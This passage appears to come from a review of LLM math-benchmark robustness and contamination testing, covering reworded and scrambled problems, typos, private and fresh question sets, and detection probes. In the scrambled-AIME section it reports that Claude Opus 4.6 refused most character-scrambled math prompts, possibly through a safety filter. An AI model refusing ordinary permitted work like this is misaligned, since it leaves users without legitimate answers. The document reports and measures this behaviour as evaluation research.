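
*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) rewords problems as a teacher might to give each student a different version of the same question. The team took 130 high-school-level problems, half from the MATH benchmark and half from a competition website. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two new versions of every problem, changing the story and the letter for the unknown but keeping the numbers and answer. The team then checked and corrected the 520 rewordings by hand. The table gives the closed models' accuracy in percent and their variant drops in points.

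| Model | Originals | Rewordings | Drop | Drop on MATH problems | Drop on website problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 | −0.2 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 91.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 73.9 | 70.6 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 6.2 |

Kirtane and colleagues expected no drop and interpret the drops they found as a sign that models rely on surface features. The evidence from the closed models is weak. A drop of 3.3 points is about four problems out of 130. By Wang's rule of thumb, a single paired comparison at Claude Opus's accuracy has a standard error of 3.8 points, and averaging over four rewordings reduces it to about 3. Both Claude drops are therefore about one standard error, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is about two.

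Claude's and Flash's losses are also mostly on the website problems. If these models had memorised the wording of MATH, a widely copied benchmark, they should have lost at least as much on its problems. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the website problems were public too.

The choice of rewording may have exaggerated the losses. Kirtane and colleagues first tried four kinds of rewording on a single problem, with five runs per model, and kept the kind on which the strongest models did worst. In the original problem, two dog walkers look after 16 and 12 dogs. The ratio of their pay "would be the same" if the first took on 4x more dogs or if x dogs moved from the second to the first, and the answer is x = 5. The chosen rewording is about two book collectors whose ratio "would remain the same" if the first acquired 4y more books. Taken literally, this means that the ratio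 stays at 16 to 12, which is impossible unless y is zero, and the problem rules that out.

GPT-4o solved the original in all five runs but this version in only one. In every run, it also solved the two trial rewordings that kept "would be the same", but it never solved the other one that used "remain". Probably few of the 520 rewordings are as bad as this, since GPT-5 gave the expected answer to 96.9% of them. However, a model can also reach the expected answer to a bad rewording by guessing what the writer meant.

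### Scrambled competition problems

A program can change a text without introducing such ambiguities. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) introduces 13 changes that a script can reverse exactly. It applies them to the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers. Some changes substitute words, while others mix in the text of a second problem, reverse parts of the text, or lay the characters out in a grid. For 12 of the 13, the prompt explains the change and tells the model to restore the problem before solving it.

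Each closed model had 8 tries at every version and could use up to 32,000 tokens per response. Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. The five open-weight models had average losses of up to 54%. These figures are probably shares of the original score rather than percentage points, because some open-weight models lost 100% on individual changes. For a model that starts near 100%, the two measures are almost the same.

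The averages combine changes that had very different effects. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. A 34-point loss on one of 13 changes adds about 2.6 points to Gemini's average loss, roughly a third of the total.

Claude's 52% loss has a different cause. Golikov and colleagues reviewed its responses and found that it had refused most of the prompts that rearranged individual characters. They attribute the loss to these refusals, not to faulty reasoning, and suggest that Anthropic's safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions.

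Outsiders cannot check the hypothesis that a separate filter stopped the request, because they can't see whether a filter or the model itself refused it, or what triggered the refusal. The decoding instructions alone are unlikely to be the trigger, because Claude handled prompts with substituted words, which carried similar instructions. A tester could try scrambling harmless text that contains no mathematics. If Claude refused that too, the scrambling would be the likely trigger, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the filter or the model was responsible.

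### Counting refusals and cut-off answers

Golikov and colleagues count a response that reaches the token limit as a failure, and their chart combines refusals and failed answers in one segment of each bar. Readers therefore can't calculate how well Claude did on the prompts it accepted. The invented counts below, for 60 problems with 8 tries each, show how much this matters.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Cut off | Total |
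|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 456 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 480 |
| Scrambled text | 216 | 24 | 216 | 24 | 480 |

The same responses give a drop of 50, 13 or 6 points, depending on which of them the tester counts.

| Calculation | Original | Scrambled | Drop | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of all responses | 95% | 45% | 50 points | How often does a user get the right answer? |
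| Correct out of those not refused | 95% | 82% | 13 points | How well does the system do, within the token limit, on prompts it accepts? |
| Correct out of finished answers | 96% | 90% | 6 points | How often is a finished answer right? |

The refusal rate, which rises from 0% to 45%, is a result in its own right for anyone deciding whether to use the system.

None of these drops measures reasoning alone. The first includes refusals, while the other two leave out prompts that may have been harder than the rest. The model's accuracy on scrambled text would be 45% if it would have failed every prompt it refused or did not finish, and 95%, with no drop, if it would have solved them all. The counts can't narrow this range. A higher token limit would settle many of the cut-off cases, but refusals may persist even if the tester keeps repeating the prompt. If a system refuses every prompt with a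 certain kind of change, testers can't tell from its answers how well it reasons on such prompts.

The token limit, which the tester sets through the API, can matter as much as the scrambling. On one grid layout, the open-weight model Nemotron-7B got nothing right and wrote 27,000 tokens on average, so close to the limit of 32,000 that it must have been cut off in many attempts. Golikov and colleagues interpret such long responses as unproductive loops. They may be right, but ruling out slow progress would require a higher limit. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude at their highest reasoning settings, which tend to use the most tokens, so cut-off answers could explain some of these models' losses too.

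### Why 480 answers are not 480 questions

Eight tries at the same problem form a cluster, as variants from one template do. The 480 tries are therefore equivalent to 480 / (1 + 7r) independent questions, where 1 + 7r is the design effect and r is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between problems.

| Share of variance from differences between problems | Equivalent number of independent questions | Standard error of a 90% score |
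|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 1.4 points |
| Half | 107 | 2.9 points |
| All | 60 | 3.9 points |

The same issue affects the drop. Suppose a model gives 16 fewer correct answers out of 480 after scrambling, a drop of 3.3 points, close to GPT-5.4's average loss. If all the losses come from two problems that go from eight correct tries to none, the 60 per-problem differences have a standard error of 2.3 points, and the drop could easily be chance. If they come from 16 problems that each go from eight correct tries to seven, the standard error is only 0.7 points, and the drop is clear. A calculation that treats the 480 answers as independent gives the same standard error in both cases.

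Each closed model gave 6,240 answers to scrambled problems across the 13 changes, but those problems all come from the same 60 originals. All 13 drops in score are also measured against the same eight tries at each original.

Without results for each problem, readers can still calculate an upper limit on the standard error of a model's average drop, d. If scrambling makes no problem easier, the standard error is largest when the drop is total on some problems and zero on the rest, which gives √(d(1 − d)/60). If the reported losses are in percentage points, this limit is 2.2 points for GPT-5.4, 3.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's loss is about eight standard errors and Gemini's is a little over two, so both are probably real for problems of this type. GPT-5.4's loss is only 1.4 standard errors on this cautious estimate, so it could be chance.

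### Whether decoding tests reasoning

Golikov and colleagues describe reasoning as manipulating symbols in deliberate steps, and decoding a text by a rule given in the prompt fits that description. They also argue that a person with pen and paper could decode every version, although they give no human scores. On this view, a model that solves a hard competition problem but can't follow a simple written procedure lacks a general skill that reasoning requires.

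The objection is that language models read tokens, not single letters, and rearranging the letters replaces familiar tokens with unusual fragments. A person copying the same text sees each letter. Small copying errors also add up. A model that copies each character correctly 99.9% of the time reproduces a 300-character problem without error only 74% of the time. It can often repair a misspelt word, but not a wrong digit. A reader can't tell from the final answer whether the model misread the problem or failed to solve it.

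Both sides have a point, because the test measures decoding and solving together. A tester could separate the two skills by also asking the model to restore the text without solving the problem. If the skills are independent, a model that restores 90% of the problems correctly and solves 95% of the originals should solve about 86% of the scrambled ones. A much lower score would suggest that decoding interferes with the mathematics.

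Golikov and colleagues tested for such interference without scrambling by putting several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. The open-weight models did worse on the last problem when others came before it, while the closed models were less affected. A long stretch of earlier work can therefore harm later reasoning in open-weight models, which could explain part of their losses on scrambled text, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

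A good score could also reflect memorisation. The decoded text is the published problem, with the same numbers and answer. The problems and their solutions were public before these 2026 models came out, so a model could decode a problem and then recall its solution. GPT-5.4's small drop in score is good evidence that it can follow the decoding rules, but it does not rule out memorisation.

### Typing errors

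Ordinary typing errors also break words into unusual tokens. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced typos into a tenth of the words, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. They tested GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off and again with it set to high, using 100 questions each from GSM8K and three other benchmarks, which test reading comprehension, everyday physical knowledge and the ability to pick the likely continuation of a passage. The table gives accuracy in percent.

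| Benchmark and setting | No errors | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| All four, reasoning high | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K, reasoning off | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| GSM8K, reasoning high | 96 | 87 | 73 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the model more fragile, and suggest that a longer chain of steps spreads an early misreading. With wrong-key typing errors, the average drop was 5.5 points larger with reasoning than without. Assuming the errors in the two drops are independent, that difference has a standard error of at least 2.3 points, even if no typing error turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the result is suggestive at best. It also varies by benchmark. On the physical-knowledge questions, reasoning reduced the drop from 16 points to 8.

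In contrast, *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that asking a different closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, to reason step by step slightly reduced the harm from changed prompts. Both results could be right, since the models, the changes and the form of reasoning all differ.

Some typing errors change the problem itself. If the 12 pencils per box in Maya's problem become 21, the correct answer is 69, but the answer key still gives 33. Zhu and colleagues found that, among GSM8K problems four open-weight models had originally solved, the models failed 77% of those in which swapped characters affected a number and 33% of the others.

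Zhu and colleagues then compared errors in text that the model needed to solve the problem with errors in an irrelevant sentence. Errors in the needed text lowered the open-weight models' scores by 21 points. Errors in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the loss on GSM8K may therefore reflect missing information that reasoning cannot recover. Despite their paper's title, Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to the damaged input and describe the models' reasoning as intact.

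### Changes partway through a longer task

The tests described so far present the whole problem in one prompt. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text during a conversation. They turned 620 problems in mathematics and the natural sciences into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later steps depend on earlier results. They ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, three times each on the normal and changed tasks.

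Three of the 13 kinds of change mostly preserve the scientific content: using a different technical term, unit or symbol. Each of these lowered the models' accuracy by between 5.2 and 5.6 points on average. The table gives the accuracy of two closed models in percent, before and after the change.

| Model | Changed terms | Changed symbols |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 89.3 → 82.8 | 89.4 → 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.7 → 81.0 | 82.6 → 78.2 |

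Claude Opus 5 lost less in both cases, but GPT-5.6 still solved more of the changed tasks.

Even a change in wording or layout can add work. One task gives an electron's mass in grams instead of kilograms, so the solver has to convert it. Another swaps the letters for a cylinder's radius and height halfway through the calculation. The model kept using the old formula and got a volume of 50π instead of 20π. The instruction was clear, so this is a real mistake, but it shows a failure to track new definitions more than sensitivity to notation.

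A changed term lowered the models' scores by about 3.4 points when it came early in the conversation and 9.6 when it came late. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late change leaves less opportunity to notice and correct a mistake.

The other ten kinds of change remove necessary information, introduce false or conflicting claims, or push the model towards an unsupported conclusion. Most lower accuracy far more, and altered data lowers it by 44 points on average. These losses measure whether the model challenges what the user tells it. They are not variant drops, because the model no longer has the same sound information.

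The grading may also have enlarged the drops. Lyu and colleagues counted a task as solved only if Claude Opus 5 and the human graders all accepted the answer and the working, so any disagreement counted as a failure. If unfamiliar terms or symbols made the graders disagree more often, some of the measured drop came from the grading. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the models under test, although the graders did not know which model had produced each response.

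## New and private questions

A model trained on a published problem has an advantage on every variant of it. Testers can remove that advantage by asking questions that were not in the model's training data. They can get such questions in three main ways.

| Design | Why the questions should be new to the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Twin benchmark | People write new questions in the style of a known benchmark and keep them private | The twin may be easier or harder than the benchmark |
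| Fresh examination | The questions appear after the model's release | Similar questions may already be online |
| Private set | The owner never publishes the questions | Outsiders cannot check the questions or the answers |

### A twin of GSM8K

In 2024, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, paid people about $180,000 to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitates GSM8K. The models tested on it are now obsolete, but *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how the researchers matched its difficulty to that of GSM8K.

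Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a set number of steps, so that short and long problems would occur in the same proportions as in GSM8K. A second person solved the problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Only 1,419 of the first 2,108 problems passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the team removed another 170 to make the answers in the two sets similar in size.

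Tests on people suggest that the new problems closely matched those in GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, a group of 14 solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones, a difference well within chance. Two models that could not have seen GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved only about 1% of each, too few for a useful comparison.

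The table gives some of the results, in percent, with the drop in points.

| Model | Access | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | Closed | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |
| Mistral Medium | Closed | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Open-weight | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
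| Phi-2 | Open-weight | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Open-weight | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |

The leading closed models showed no clear drop, while many smaller open-weight models lost several points. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite this study as finding drops of up to 13%, but the largest drop in its current results is 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat.

The two sets contain different questions, so their results cannot be paired. GPT-4o's drop has a standard error of about 1 point, so the true drop could be as large as about 2 points. For Mistral Medium's loss, the study reports a p-value of 0.018 and calls the test two-sided, but that value is one-sided. The two-sided value is 0.035, which is weak evidence for one model out of 63.

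The results also depended on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples, Llama 3 8B's drop shrank to 2.3 points, while the April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 3.5 points and the May version gained 1.4. The pattern across model families is therefore more reliable than the result for any single model.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' steady scores. The models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones, or their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully. The team favours the first, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family that showed no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic reasoning. Phi-2, for example, solved half of the new problems.

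### Contests as fresh examinations

Mathematics contests supply new questions every year, and the organisers check them for originality. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran models on the problems within hours or days of each contest. Each model attempted every problem four times. A program compared the final answers with the official ones, a language model checked the program's decisions, and people reviewed any disagreements. The public leaderboard flags models that came out after the contest.

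The team also looked for inflated scores on the 2024 AIME by comparing them with scores on the 2025 contest. The two years' problems may differ in difficulty, so they used students' results to adjust for this. For example, if students at a certain rank scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024. Many models exceeded their predicted 2024 scores, often by 10% to 20%, and the open-weight QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

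Memorisation of the 2024 AIME is a good explanation, though the evidence is weaker for any single model. With 30 problems a year and four tries at each, the difference between a model's scores for the two years has a standard error of roughly 8 points at 80% accuracy, if half the variance comes from differences between problems. An excess of 10 to 20 points is about one to two and a half standard errors. Many models exceeded the prediction, but they all answered the same 60 problems, and the 2024 set may have suited models better than students. The smaller excess on HMMT makes this less likely.

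Math contests are now too easy for the best models. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists MathArena scores of 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 99.2% for GPT-5.4 on the 2026 AIME. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena has replaced its contests with questions from new research papers.

For ArXivMath, GPT-6 Astra reads recent papers each month and writes questions with a single answer. It then checks that each question is complete and does not give its answer away, and a person reviews the result. In August 2026, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. The tested models can run code but have no internet access, because the source papers are public. MathArena retires each edition after three months. The table shows percent accuracy on the latest three editions.

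| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol leads MathArena overall with 80.6%. That score also includes a test of whether models admit that a false claim can't be proved and a test of formal proofs, which a computer checks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 35.8% on the formal proofs, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 47.2%.

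Dekoninck and colleagues say that models almost always do about equally well on editions from before and after their release, and take this as a sign that contamination is limited. The comparison can detect only large effects. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in late September, scored 6.2 points lower on the October edition than on the August one, but with about 50 questions in each edition, that difference has a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by almost the same amount and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 19 points, so the October questions may also have been harder.

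Using one company's model to write the questions could favour that company's models. Dekoninck and colleagues reply that ArXivMath scores correlate at 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, another hard benchmark, whose questions come from human experts. But that correlation could stay high even if every OpenAI model gained a few extra points on ArXivMath, because it measures whether scores rise and fall together.

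### Why "after the release date" is weaker than it sounds

A question can be newer than the model and still closely resemble an older one. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems in a similar form. If a model could solve six of those eight AIME problems unaided, remembering solutions to the other two would raise its score by about 7 points. Most of the eight were among the easier problems, and the team concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results. A search can also miss older versions that are worded differently.

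Balunovic and colleagues criticise variants for keeping the original's reasoning pattern, whereas new contest problems should require new strategies. The eight AIME problems show that variants and new contest problems differ in this respect only by degree.

Practice on similar questions can raise a score even if no question leaks. Dekoninck and colleagues used their own procedure to make almost 6,000 questions from older papers, then trained a small open-weight model on a larger model's answers to them. The small model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath questions from April and May, and 10.6 points on a true/false test built from false claims. Some of the gain may be mathematical skill and some may be familiarity with the format, and testing on new questions of the same type can't separate the two.

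A closed model's release date doesn't reliably show which problems it could have trained on, because the developer can update the model after release. Balunovic and colleagues consider this risk minimal in their tests because the few days between contest and test are too short to train on the new problems. The risk is greater when someone runs the same contest months later.

### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

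FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a first version with 350 problems, only 12 of them public. However, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has access to the statements and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 questions.

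Many FrontierMath contributors learned of OpenAI's role only after the company announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. In the discussion of the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI has said it did not use them to guide the development of o1 or o3.

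None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. But outsiders can't verify a verbal agreement, and a promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule out other uses. A developer could test several versions of a model on them and release the one that scores highest. Balunovic and colleagues count this kind of selection as contamination too. They also object that giving one company access puts its competitors at a disadvantage.

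The holdout allows a direct test. If an OpenAI model does much better on the questions the company can see than on the holdout, and other companies' models do not, OpenAI's access is the likely reason. The test isn't very sensitive, though. With 50 questions in the holdout and 240 other private ones, a gap of less than roughly 15 points could be due to chance for a model that solves about half of them.

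Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that private question sets make independent checks harder, and that constantly renewing questions makes progress harder to track. They propose publishing each question as the numbers a model computes while reading it. Another model could use these numbers to answer the question, but not to train on it. Outsiders could not test closed models this way, because loading the numbers requires access to the model's internals.

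Another option is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI has collected unsolved research problems whose solutions a program can check. A model that solves one cannot have recalled a published solution, because none existed. However, even a very capable model might solve none of them.

### Sending a private question through an API

To test a closed model on a private question, the tester has to send its full text to the developer's servers. The developer can then read and store the question, together with the model's answer. The tester keeps the official answer, but a good model's stored answer will usually be correct.

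A contract's retention term sets how long the provider may keep the text, and its training term sets whether the provider may train models on it. A provider with a short retention period could still train on the text before deleting it, and one that promises not to train may still keep it. Terms may also differ between an API and a consumer app, or make exceptions for safety reviews and legal orders. Testers therefore need to check the terms for their own account on the day of the test. Strict terms give testers a legal claim if the provider breaks them, but no way to find out whether it has.

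Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions through APIs to test the closed models. They believed that providers typically do not train on such data, but they kept a small reserve of finished questions that they never sent. If a later model scores higher on the sent questions than on the reserve, the sent questions may have leaked into its training data. A small reserve can detect only a large gap, however. If it held 100 questions and scores were near 90%, the gap would have to be about 6 points to exceed chance.

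Questions can leak in other ways during a test. A tester who uses a closed model to grade the answers usually sends it the official answers too. A model with web access may send parts of a question to a search engine.

### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 research calculations whose answers had not appeared in public. Specialists in theoretical physics supplied the problems, and a leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues added specific values where necessary so that each answer was a number, or a list of numbers, that a model could not easily guess. Five models worked on the problems once with web search and once without, and could run code both times.

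| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems (98%) with web search, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The 95% interval for that score is about 89% to nearly 100%. Without web search, the model failed three problems it had solved with search and solved no new ones. A 3-to-0 split gives an exact p-value of 0.25, so the difference could be due to chance. The same is true of its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 with web search, which is also a 3-to-0 split.

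The unpublished questions were often close to published work. Some contributors took a calculation from their notes, but more often they changed a problem from one of their recent papers. These changed problems are much like parametric variants of published research. One, about black holes, moves a calculation from five dimensions to four. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a paper it had found instead of those in the question. It did not make this mistake without web access.

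The models scored similarly with and without web search, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A model that cannot have memorised the answer to a new question can therefore still recall the formulas it needs, much as a physicist would. The team also could not rule out that some answers had leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The questions are now public, so later models may have been trained on them.

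### When the official answer is wrong

Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers matched the corrected ones. If three official answers had stayed wrong, a perfect solver could have scored at most 94%.

This kind of check misses any mistake that a model and the expert both make, because only a disagreement gives the team a reason to look again. Some questions were also unclear. After the final runs, the team found two that did not fully specify their conventions, and accepted each convention the models had used. The one problem that no model solved asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and the expected solution departs from the usual meaning of some terms in the question.

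New questions are especially prone to such errors because few people have read them. In GSM1k, a third of the first drafts failed a check in which a second person solved them, though some of those failures were probably the solver's mistake. At least one unclear question remained after the check. In it, Janet has heard 12 albums and wants to reach 20 by the end of the week. Today is Thursday, and the solver must find how many albums she has to hear per day by Saturday. The official answer is 4, which assumes that she hears none on Thursday.

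Errors in the official answers can produce a false drop in accuracy. If 1% of the official answers are wrong in an old benchmark and 4% are wrong in its twin, a perfect solver scores 99% on the old benchmark and 96% on the twin. Readers can find and report such errors in a public benchmark, but with a private one they have to trust the owner.

### What variants can measure that new questions cannot

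New questions rule out remembered answers better than variants do. GPT-6 Astra cannot have looked up 49 unpublished results, but a model that solves Kirtane and colleagues' reworded problems may have remembered the answers, because the rewording did not change them.

If a model solves only 60% of a new set, the score alone doesn't show whether the model struggles with unfamiliar questions or the questions are simply hard. Kirtane and colleagues could measure GPT-5's drop of 0.8 points because they had the original questions. A set written to match an existing benchmark, like GSM1k, also gives a drop, but only between two overall averages, and that drop depends on how well the writers matched the difficulty.

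When experts adapt published calculations, as many did for *TheoPhysEval*, testers could combine the two approaches by asking each model both the published and new versions and comparing the results pair by pair. This would show whether the model does better on the calculation it may have read. Finding a small effect would take more than 50 pairs. With 50, a significant result would require the model to fail at least six new versions after solving the published ones, which is already a drop of 12 points.

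## Testing whether a closed model has already seen a benchmark

Most published scores come from public benchmarks, so testers want to know whether a model has already seen the questions. The surest way to find out is to search its training data, which outsiders can't do for a closed model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions. ZebraLogic is a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the developers had reported Olmo's scores. The developers have since fixed the error.

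The next best tests measure the probability a model assigns to a question's text. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens in a question. A high average suggests that the model has seen the question, because text it has seen contains few very unlikely tokens. But most closed APIs no longer return log probabilities, and those that do usually return them only for the model's answer, not for the question.

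Even these tests raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) presents a test that also needs log probabilities, although its title refers to black box models. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's test files as contaminated on two models that could not have seen them. One model predated MMLU, and the other had trained only on medical literature.

### Completing a question

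Other tests need only the text of the model's answers. Suppose Maya's pencil problem comes from a public benchmark. The tester sends the first two sentences, "Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils", and asks the model to continue the problem word for word.

The published text continues with Maya giving 15 pencils to her brother. The first two sentences don't suggest the number 15 or a brother, so a model that supplies both has probably seen the problem. A model that instead continues with a question about Maya's total number of pencils may have guessed a natural ending.

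Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave a model the beginnings of ten items from a dataset and asked it to complete them, once with the dataset's name in the prompt and once without. They treated the dataset as contaminated if naming it brought the completions significantly closer to the real text. Under a second rule, one exact match or two near-exact matches among the ten prompts that named the dataset was enough. The second rule can wrongly flag a dataset if its endings are predictable. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing each ending exactly, it will produce at least one exact match in ten about 40% of the time.

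Golchin and Surdeanu's best-known example comes from WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The first part describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." Given the dataset's name, GPT-4 produced the exact second part, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain such an improvement. But WNLI creates each second part by replacing a pronoun from the first with a noun, so a model that knew only this format could have produced the same sentence.

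They also trained GPT-3.5 on several datasets, and the probe then found exact copies. This shows that the probe can detect recent, deliberate exposure, but not how often it misses a text that appeared once in a huge training set.

### Restoring a removed answer option

For a multiple-choice benchmark, the tester can hide a wrong option and ask the model to restore it. Suppose the options for Maya's problem are 33, 48, 63 and 26. Hiding 63 would be a poor test, because a model can get it by adding 15 to 48 instead of subtracting it. Hiding 26 would be better, because no obvious mistake leads to it.

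Results vary widely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI models restored more than 50% of the hidden MMLU options exactly in the original 2023 study of this method. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) got 15.6% for GPT-4o on 513 MMLU questions.

Their headline figure is much higher, with signs of memorisation on an average of 72.5% of questions across six models. They counted any question for which the model restored half the words of an option or filled in one missing word of the question, which is often possible from context. They had no unseen questions for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the 72.5% came from guessing.

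*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, May 2026) compares models' performance on new and published questions in option-restoration tests, where the model must supply a hidden answer option. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on three published benchmarks and on new multiple-choice questions that their system, FLAME, generated from machine learning and finance textbooks. They used only questions with short or numerical options and showed the model the options that came before the hidden one.

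All three models restored far fewer options on the new questions than on the published ones. They still restored some of the new ones, which Islam and colleagues attribute to patterns in the options. For example, a model shown 10, 20 and 30 may well guess 40. The success rate on new questions therefore gives a baseline for guessing, but only if the published options are no more predictable than the new ones. Gemini had written the new questions and Claude had checked them, which could have helped both models guess the hidden options. That would have narrowed the gap between published and new questions, so it can't explain why the gap exists.

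### What a positive or negative result establishes

If a model exactly reproduces a long passage from a benchmark question that nobody could guess, that is strong evidence that the passage, or a close copy, was in its training data, unless the product retrieved it through a hidden web search. The match doesn't show how many other benchmark questions were in the training data, or whether the model would have failed this question without the exposure.

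A negative result establishes much less, because the probe may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of exposed questions that a probe is likely to detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions, and the probe's average score is e standard deviations higher on seen questions than on unseen ones. If the model has seen a share α of the questions, the average score over all m questions rises by α × e standard deviations. The standard error of that average is 1/√m standard deviations. A one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm needs a rise of 2.49 standard errors to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

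With 100 questions and e = 1, the model must have seen about 25% of the benchmark for the probe to detect this reliably. With e = 0.2, the formula gives 124%, so the probe could easily miss a benchmark the model had seen in full. These figures are rough, because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small sets of questions. Measuring e also requires some questions the model is known to have seen and some it is known not to have seen, and outsiders rarely have both for a closed model.

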